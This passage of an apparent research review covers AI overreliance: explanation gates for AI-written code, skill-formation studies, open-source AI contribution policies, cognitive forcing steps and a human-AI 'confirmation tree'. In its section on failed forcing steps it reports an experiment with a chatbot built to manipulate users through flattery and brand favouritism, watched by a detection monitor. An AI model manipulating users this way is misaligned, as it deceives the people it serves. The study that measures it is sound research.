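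The gate added about 16 minutes, or a third, to the building time. That comes to about 43 minutes of extra work for each additional person who could repair the fault. But every program in the experiment broke. If only one program in ten needed such a repair, the gate would add about seven hours of work for each extra repair. The gate would also help less if an AI could do the repairing, and a current model would probably find this particular fault quickly. Being able to repair code unaided matters most when the model isn't available or when somebody has to judge whether its repair is right.

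Explaining the code may not be what made the difference. The main reason for doubt is that the question in the window was about state updates, and the later fault was in how the program updated its state. The gated group had therefore practised on almost exactly the question they would need to answer. If the fault had been in the login page, they might have done no better than the unrestricted group. They also got guiding questions from GPT-4o, which is a form of tutoring, and spent longer with the code. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed. A fairer test would make another group wait equally long and put the fault in a part of the program that the gate's questions hadn't covered.

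Sankaranarayanan also combines the two results into one number, "epistemic debt", by subtracting the percentage of people who repaired the fault from the average program score, which is the percentage of features that worked. The debt is 69.3 for unrestricted AI and 27.6 with the gate. I would ignore this number and read the two results separately, because the two percentages measure different things.

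Passing the gate didn't guarantee understanding either. Ten of the 26 people who faced it gave explanations that GPT-4o accepted but still couldn't repair their code. The 26 needed an average of 2.4 attempts each time the gate stopped them, and in 62% of the rejected attempts they repeated the AI's wording or the names in the code without explaining any cause. (It's unclear how Sankaranarayanan classified these, since the add-on recorded only the length of each explanation, not its text.) One participant who kept giving such circular answers ran out of time on the repair. The add-on also reversed edits that people made directly in the file to avoid the window.

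Participants built their programs and repaired them straight afterward, all in a single two-hour session. Nobody knows whether the benefit would last until a program broke months later. Experienced programmers may also understand most AI-written code from reading it, in which case the gate would only slow them down.

### People who ask for explanations learn more

The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the fault had asked the assistant an average of 4.2 questions about how the code worked, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among more experienced programmers.

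Shen and Tamkin asked 52 people, most of them working developers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. They suggest that people without AI learned from hitting more errors and fixing them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

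From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
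| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last row is the closest to what a gate is meant to enforce, but it includes only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or able to begin with.

Larger experiments fit the same pattern and have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to AI raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while people who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In separate trials with 1,222 people, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mostly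 among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. So AI doesn't always damage learning, and the way people use it probably matters a good deal. Sankaranarayanan's experiment adds to this evidence because it randomly assigned who had to explain.

People who aren't required to explain AI-assisted work can do it well and still retain little. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared students who wrote short programs using ChatGPT with students who could only search the web. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programs, against 69% for the web-search group. On questions about the same tasks two days later, the ChatGPT users scored 39%, against 52% for the web-search group.

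### What if a model writes the explanation?

The obvious way to get around a requirement to explain AI work is to have a model write the explanation, and many people would do this even if the rules forbade it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

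Participants could have passed the gate in the same way, by asking Claude, which was available beside their code throughout, for an explanation to copy into the window. Sankaranarayanan monitored pasted text in the group without AI but describes no such check on the explanations, so Claude may have written some of the 412 that people submitted.

In several of these experiments, the most successful participants used AI to understand the code. The problem is that people can also pass on the AI's explanation without taking it in, and a written answer looks the same either way. A better test of understanding is to ask them questions they can't see in advance, with the AI switched off.

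*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a version of this on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could write their programs with AI, and an AI then examined them on what they had submitted. All 247 students sat at least one exam. The paper calls the exams oral, although students typed their answers. Each student had 16 minutes for three questions about specific lines of their own code, such as why a function was empty or what the program would do with a different input. Questions got harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one. A second model graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the transcript. The exam counted for three quarters of the mark.

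Teachers could learn almost nothing from ordinary automated tests about which students understood their programs, because the median score was 100 on both exercises that had them. Exam scores on the last exercise ranged from 48 to 97. They had no measurable correlation with the quality of the student's code (−0.07) but correlated moderately with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42). Both results fit an exam that measures understanding, but they also fit one that measures a general talent for exams. Sarne and colleagues haven't compared the marks with those of human examiners. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether expecting an exam made students understand their code better or repair it more easily.

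Two of their cases show how live questions can test whether students understand code, whether or not they wrote it. One student's code looked strongly AI-generated, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another couldn't explain a command that ended a loop in their submitted program, insisted that the loop kept running, and asked for a different question because they hadn't written that line. That student still scored 69, so the grading was fairly forgiving.

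Live questioning only works as a defence if the person can't consult a model during it. Bar-Ilan used a room with a single locked-down computer and two cameras, and the instructor reviewed samples of the recordings. Someone answering from home could type each question into a phone. A student can also have a model explain the code the night before and learn the explanation, but a student who can then answer unexpected questions about the code has arguably met the course's aim.

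Staff time used to be the main obstacle to oral exams. Sarne and colleagues cite a course where 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. Their system cost at most $1.37 per exam in model fees, but people still had to correct its mistakes. The code-grading model wrongly took marks off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Only five appeals concerned the exam itself, and staff upheld all five.

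### Open-source projects that expect an answer

Open-source software projects have been adding rules that require contributors to explain their changes. Outsiders propose changes to a project in *pull requests*, and its maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept them. AI has made it easy to propose code that the contributor doesn't understand, which leaves the maintainers to figure out how it works.

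The LLVM project, which makes widely used tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool as long as they read and review everything it produces before asking anybody else to. They must also "be able to answer questions about their work during review". LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description of the change themselves, including its purpose and anything they are unsure of. It forbids using AI on the easy tasks it sets aside for newcomers, because those tasks are meant for learning. A maintainer who suspects a breach can ask the contributor to explain why the change deserves a review, and moderators can lock the discussion if the change doesn't improve. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that an earlier draft of the policy used the vague phrase "owning the contribution", which its author replaced with the duties to review the work and answer questions.

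Other projects have similar rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, quote rust-analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, which requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". PostHog, which makes analytics software, tells contributors to "be ready to explain" their code. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, mostly from very popular projects, and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code, while 67.3% require a high level of human involvement. That category includes reviewing and testing as well as understanding, so fewer than 67.3% may require an explanation. At least one project, gemini-voyager, tells contributors they needn't fully understand every line.

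Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, find that projects use these rules to protect their maintainers' limited attention and keep somebody accountable, as well as to help newcomers learn. The rules aren't mainly meant to make contributors better at repairs. A contributor who can answer questions saves the maintainer time even if they never touch the code again.

There is little evidence on whether the rules work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. This is a correlation, and projects that adopt a policy may differ in other ways. In the paper's own survey, 239 code reviewers said their willingness to review AI-written changes depended on factors such as a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a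 contributor who responds. These answers describe what reviewers say they would do, and the survey didn't measure whether responsive contributors write better code.

Many contributors ignore the rules. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of these, and maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141. The monthly number of marked pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, while many projects were introducing policies. This doesn't show that the policies failed, because AI use was also growing and a policy may encourage maintainers to mark more pull requests. The sample also excludes people who read the rules and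 then submitted good work or chose not to submit anything.

Review discussions are in writing and can last for days, so a contributor can paste the maintainer's question into a chatbot. LLVM's policy discourages this, and 27.8% of the policies in Hora and colleagues' sample forbid AI-written communication. Maintainers can only guess who is complying. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers gave "looks AI" as a reason for marking or closing 117 pull requests, but a careful contributor with stiff English could be flagged for the same reason.

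Office managers can check whether someone is able to correct AI work more easily than a maintainer dealing with strangers can. Before signing, the head of purchasing can ask the analyst in person which supplier would win if delivery charges doubled, and have her change the figure in the spreadsheet without the chatbot. This takes a few minutes and, unlike an explanation, directly tests whether she can make the correction.

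## Which forced questions and delays work, and which fail?

Written reasons and explanation gates add minutes of work, so researchers have also tried quicker forcing steps, such as a short delay, a button that reveals the AI's answer, or a brief question about it. Some of these reduced overreliance and others had no detectable effect. Even the best-known of the successful steps did not raise people's overall accuracy.

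The idea comes from medicine, where forcing steps include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis. These steps are based on evidence that doctors often misdiagnose because they take a mental shortcut, not because they lack knowledge. If so, stopping to think can help a doctor find the mistake, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the answer.

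### Three ways to hold back the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and four possible replacements, and explained its suggestions with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. It picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

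The three forcing steps changed when people saw this advice:

- People made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Buçinca and colleagues compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of the two also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. They also had people do the task without AI. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two designs. It leaves out 49 others who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results describe people who made at least some effort.

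| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on what to remove, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On the first choice, the forcing steps cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. People who had never seen the wrong advice still did much better.

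Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, which suggests that people did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts the gain at about five correct first choices per 100 meals where the AI was wrong, and the loss at about four where it was right. Accepting every suggestion would have got the first choice right 75% of the time, well above either group's accuracy.

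The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. Making people wait 30 seconds, without requiring them to do anything, worked about as well as making them decide first, although a larger experiment might have found a difference between the two.

### The people who gained most liked the steps least

According to the paper's abstract, people gave "the least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the ratings themselves show milder dislike. On five-point scales, people found the forcing steps more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was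 wrong. That could be because people who trust a system follow more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

The dislike was clearer among people with a high *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. In the high half, forcing steps lowered average trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system often from 3.75 to 3.44. In the low half, neither rating changed significantly.

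The high half also gained more. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people who made both choices correctly from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half, where the rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing steps could therefore widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't, but their evidence for this is weaker than these figures suggest. On the first choice alone, the high half improved from 8% to 29% and the low half from 9% to 26%, and both gains were statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues also tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one doesn't establish that the two differ.

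Later findings on this trait conflict. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar effect among 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. Their general willingness to think mattered more than their wish to check its claims on a particular subject. But Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. An office would therefore have little basis for using a personality questionnaire to decide who gets a forcing step.

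Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest steps only on the few decisions they are likely to improve, for example when the AI's confidence is low. This would limit the annoyance and leave most of the AI's correct suggestions alone. But if decisions are selected by the AI's confidence, a falsehood it gives with high confidence would pass without a check.

### Questions about an AI's plan

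Many AI tools now show users a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice mistakes in it. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidier version of city council minutes. Three of the plans contained a *seeded error*, a mistake that experimenters plant to see whether reviewers catch it. One had an unsuitable step, another lacked an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps. Each of these mistakes carried over into the draft.

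Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready the work was, and then did one of four things:

| Group | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in including it |
| What if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption question, then the what-if question |
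| No questions | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |

They then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as overreliance whenever someone wrote feedback accepting work that contained a seeded error.

Unlike in the meal experiment, people answered these questions with the AI's work already in front of them. Ghosh and colleagues say Buçinca's participants had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but they weren't asked to do so in any of the meal experiment's three steps.

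Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between them was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the difference between each kind of question and clicking "Proceed". Assumption questions may have helped a little, what-if questions may have done a little harm, or both. The paper's abstract is more favourable than its results section supports.

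| Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|
| Assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" | They did better than what-if questions, but not significantly better than no questions |
| They did not increase mental load | No group differed significantly in overall load |
| People found what-if questions more helpful | People rated the two kinds about equally and rated the combination above either |

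People's opinions were still a poor guide to what worked. Answering both kinds of question received the highest helpfulness ratings, but the group that did so was not significantly more accurate than any other. In separate interviews with 12 people who had worked with each kind of question and with neither, six preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions.

A further analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, appears to contradict the main result. In this model, assumption questions multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.45 compared with no questions (*p* = 0.002), which would make them harmful. But the model exactly reverses the raw order of the four groups. In the raw results, people asked assumption questions were the most accurate, followed by those asked both types, no questions, and what-if questions.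 The model also estimates that people did better on the flawed plans, whereas in the raw results they did worse.

Both reversals would appear if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate and vice versa. In that case, the model would be evidence that assumption questions work better than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention such an error, and they wrongly describe the adjusted order as consistent with the raw one. Until somebody checks the data, the model is poor evidence for either conclusion.

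The interviews suggest why assumption questions might work better. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. An assumption question sent them back to one step of the plan, where they noticed the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. To answer a what-if question, people have to imagine a step failing, which they can do without considering whether the step belongs in the plan. Several people found this tiring, and one complained that it "interrupted my thought process".

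### Where forcing people to respond didn't help

Vejandla and colleagues tested forcing steps on decisions with much higher stakes, about whether psychiatric patients pose a risk of violence. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 participants. The failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition.

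Bias may be especially hard to catch with this method. A system can treat one group of patients more harshly than another while each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. Someone who thinks longer about a single patient might find nothing wrong, because the bias only shows across many patients.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for these tactics. When it detected one, some participants got only a warning, while others were also asked to respond in writing.

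| | Share of manipulative recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning and written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference. The group that had to respond in writing did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the writing did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit either. The warning had already shown people where to look, so an extra demand at that point may mostly compete for the attention they need for their task.

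### Showing half an explanation

A designer can turn an explanation into a forcing step by leaving part of it out, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, reports two tests of this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one, or none.

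People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were given a partial explanation and had to fill in the gaps than when they were given none. The full explanation worked better still.

This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, because removing part of an explanation makes checking harder. On this evidence, an office gains nothing by hiding part of an explanation its staff can already check. However, people can verify the answers to these tasks on the screen, whereas a full explanation of a strategic recommendation might only make the recommendation more persuasive.

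### Leading the reviewer to the mistake

The steps with the best results tended to direct people to the mistake. Assumption questions sent reviewers back to the AI's plan, where the seeded errors were, and a highlight that changed colour at a wall eliminated overreliance in the mazes. No experiment here varied only how directly a question pointed to the error, so this pattern is only a reasonable inference.

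In the supplier memo, the chatbot left out Supplier B's delivery charge. "What would happen if B went out of business?" is a sensible question about the contract, but the analyst could answer it at length without noticing the omission. "What costs has the memo assumed are included in each price?" would probably lead her to it. An office can base questions like this on a record of its AI's past mistakes, but they will be less useful for kinds of mistake that nobody has seen yet. Missing material is also hard to find with questions about what is on the page. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers could only choose from the steps in the plan, so neither of the experiment's questions pointed directly to the essential step that one plan lacked.

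The reviewer must also be able to find the answer. Even without misleading advice, people in the meal experiment identified the right ingredient only about half the time, so there was a limit to how much making them think again could help. De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people in the partial-explanation experiments engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. But people are most likely to need a check on the problems they can't solve alone. An analyst who has never bought freight, for example, may need a list of the usual charges more than another minute to think.

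People also need to gain something from making the effort. The evidence comes mainly from the bonuses in the maze and puzzle experiments. Neither Buçinca's team nor Ghosh's varied what participants could earn. De Jong points out that many workplaces reward the opposite behaviour. They adopt AI to get through more work, and a forcing step slows down staff with productivity targets. Employers have a reason to switch if a competing product gives the same advice without the interruption.

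As with written reasons, the effect may wear off. De Jong notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions tests people in a single session. Research on computer security warnings, though, has found that people come to dismiss repeated alerts automatically. Changing a question's wording might slow this down, but people still have little reason to keep reading a question that never helps them find a mistake.

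### Is it just the interruption?

In a 2022 blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman admits that this research disappoints her. Her first reaction is to ask whether "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions". If a pop-up is enough, people weren't deliberating in the first place, and we learn little from the findings about how they reason when they do deliberate.

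She is also wary of claims that a small nudge has a large effect, because people can be thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to the same interruption. She thinks the harder cases are people who already think carefully but start from a mistaken belief. A purchasing analyst who is sure that all quoted prices include delivery could think about the memo for half an hour and still approve it.

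Hullman thinks forcing people to stop may work better than most alternatives, and that researchers should say so plainly instead of crediting a sophisticated explanation or chart for what the interruption achieved. According to a comment below the post, apparently also hers, the effect of a simple interruption shows how much attention alone can achieve, and researchers could use it as the baseline for anything more elaborate.

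Most of the experiments with questions don't compare them with a delay of the same length. Ghosh and colleagues compared their questions with a "Proceed" button, which took people almost no time, so even a clear advantage for the questions could have come from the extra time on the task. The wait in the meal experiment and the one Liu imposed on judges both suggest that a delay alone can produce some of the benefit. If a well-aimed question did no better than a blank screen shown for the same length of time, designers wouldn't need to write the question.

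### What Microsoft tells product teams

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance and listed forcing functions among the emerging remedies, along with explanations and expressions of uncertainty. It has since turned its research into instructions for AI product designers. Its *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* covers systems that draw their output from a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results.

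Teams start by estimating the risk: what mistakes the AI makes, how often, how hard they are to spot, and what harm would follow if users accepted them. They also consider the users, since people who are new to a task or know little about AI are more likely to overrely on it. To make the danger concrete, teams imagine a headline about their product's failure, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data".

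*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) sets three design goals, based on obstacles seen in several studies. Users should have a realistic idea of what the system can do, know when to verify its output, and be able to verify it without too much effort. Forcing functions come under the second goal. Microsoft's examples include giving users time to think, showing confirmation dialogues, and having an AI criticise the output or ask questions about it.

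The framework is sensible, but it groups together steps that may work very differently. A confirmation dialogue can be little more than the "Proceed" button that Ghosh and colleagues used in their comparison condition, which had no forcing step. Answering a question about a likely error takes much more effort from the user. The framework doesn't rank these options or match them to kinds of mistake.

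Microsoft warns teams that many remedies can backfire. Explanations can make people trust a system more even when the explanations are wrong, and so can the mere presence of sources. It tells teams to test each remedy with users, and suggests measuring accuracy, time and satisfaction for aids to verification. Low satisfaction may not mean that a remedy failed, because the people who gained most in the meal experiment liked the forcing steps least. A team testing a question could also give one group of users a plain delay of the same length instead, and count the correct outputs each group rejects as well as the wrong ones it accepts.

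## Should people judge before they see the AI's answer?

Reviewers have usually read the AI's answer by the time they get a question about its work. An organisation can instead ask for an *independent judgement*, which a person makes before seeing the AI's answer or anyone else's. The purchasing analyst would read the bids and choose a supplier before opening the chatbot's memo.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer can make final decisions more accurate, especially if a second person settles any disagreement with the AI. But in the main evidence for this, final decisions included more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Where the AI is much more accurate than the people, even a careful first judgement may add nothing.

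### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple way to combine independent judgements:

1. A person and an AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Let *p* be the chance that a person gets it right and *q* the chance that the AI does. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The final answer can then be right in three ways:

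| | Chance | If *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | *pq* | 0.560 |
| First person right, AI wrong, tiebreaker right | *p*²(1 − *q*) | 0.098 |
| First person wrong, AI right, tiebreaker right | *p*(1 − *p*)*q* | 0.168 |
| **Total** | *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q* | **0.826** |

If a person is right 70% of the time (*p*) and an AI is right 80% of the time (*q*), and all errors are independent, exactly one of them would be right *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 38% of the time. If a second person who is also right 70% of the time broke these ties, the final answer would be right 82.6% of the time.

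Assuming that people make independent errors is stronger than assuming that they judge independently. Two people who work separately can still make the same mistake because the question is hard.

### Ten datasets, reanalysed

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, and its advantage in the pooled data was 4.45 percentage points.

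| Task | AI accuracy | Tree's gain over advice, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) |
| Judging news headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) |
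| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) |

Four of the ten intervals include zero. The pooled figure also depends heavily on one task, because more than half of the cases are rearrest predictions, made by laypeople recruited online. The unweighted average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

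Berger and colleagues simulated the tree, which nobody in these datasets had used. For each case, they took the AI's answer and the answers of people who had judged without AI, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared this with the decisions people had made with the AI's advice. In a real office, the first person might try less hard knowing that a colleague would break ties, and the tiebreaker would know that every case reaching them was disputed. A field trial could therefore come out better or worse than the simulation.

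The tree also used more people, between 1.2 and 1.5 per case, compared with one in the usual arrangement. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second person, and Berger and colleagues didn't test advice-taking with a second person added.

They also report that the tree beat AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests. In three of the 11, people saw an explanation, such as highlighted words, but not the AI's answer. In seven of the other eight, the interval for the difference includes zero. The tree did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about those reviews only 51% of the time, so their judgments were of little use for breaking ties.

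### More right answers used, more wrong ones accepted

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice-taking when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was also 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it did not reduce overreliance.

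The difference lies in how each arrangement settles a disagreement between the first person and the AI.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person, shown the advice | Tiebreaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agreed with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, which served them well when the AI was wrong and badly when it was right. A tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend. (In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate how often anyone changed their mind.)

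Tiebreakers were right on 47% of the questions the AI got wrong, slightly worse than a coin toss. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have done as well on these questions as on any others. The errors were not independent, presumably because many of the questions the AI got wrong were hard for people too.

The worked example has the same trade-off, even when errors are independent. The table below counts mistakes in 1,000 decisions, of which the AI gets 200 wrong. The row for one person with advice uses the 34% and 80% from the datasets.

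| | Final answer matches a wrong AI | Final answer contradicts a right AI | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One person, no AI | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| One person who judges, then sees advice | 88 | 158 | 246 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 102 | 72 | 174 |

The tree makes the fewest mistakes in total but lets through just over half of the AI's wrong answers. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right, which happens with probability *p*², or 0.49. In 60 of the 102 cases that get through, the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, so nobody calls a tiebreaker.

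At the rates in the ten datasets, the tree would get about eight more decisions right per 100 because it uses more of the AI's right answers, and about 2.7 more wrong because it accepts more of the AI's mistakes. It would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were over three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a hospital screening for cancer with an AI that sometimes misses tumours.

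Berger and colleagues trace the weakness of advice-taking to two separate problems. One is a general reluctance to follow advice. The other is poor discrimination between right and wrong advice, which they measure with a formula from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*h* is the share of right advice that people follow when they initially disagree with it, and *f* is the same share for wrong advice. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often scores 0. The average rates above, 34% and 20%, give a score of about 0.43, which is only a little better than not distinguishing right advice from wrong.

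Sometimes it would be enough to make people less reluctant to follow the AI's advice. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched or beaten the AI by following more of its advice, without getting better at judging it.

The choice of tiebreaker matters too. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. People in the bottom third did 17 points better with the tree than when taking advice if their tiebreaker came from the top third, but one point worse if the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. For people in the top third, the tree was 5.6 points better with a top-third tiebreaker and 2.9 points worse with a bottom-third one. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the best tiebreakers, because the simulation used the same answers that had placed them in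 the top third. Still, an organisation with one expert and several juniors has a good reason to save the expert for disagreements.

### Judging first doesn't make people better at using advice

This doesn't show that people should judge before they see the AI's answer, because in six of the ten datasets, the people who took advice had already judged the same cases without it. In the deepfake, rearrest and smaller skin-cancer experiments, they did so immediately beforehand, and the tree still scored 4.6 to 5.8 points higher. In those experiments, the tree added a fresh person to settle the disagreement. Deciding first was also one of the forcing steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested, which together reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy about the same.

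*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of delaying or withholding the AI's advice. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. A face-recognition model classified 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment (80 people), participants could press a key to see the model's answer, and did so for 27% of the face pairs. They were no more accurate overall than when the answer always appeared. When the model was right, they did slightly worse because they often didn't see its answer. In the second experiment (77 people), the answer was always visible and participants could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They seem to have asked mainly when they doubted the model, and they were then less likely to follow its answer, even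 when it was right.

The third experiment (86 people) most closely resembled the tree. Participants first judged each pair on their own and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds. They were right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 92.3% when the answer appeared immediately, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Share of all decisions | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
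|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer they had seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
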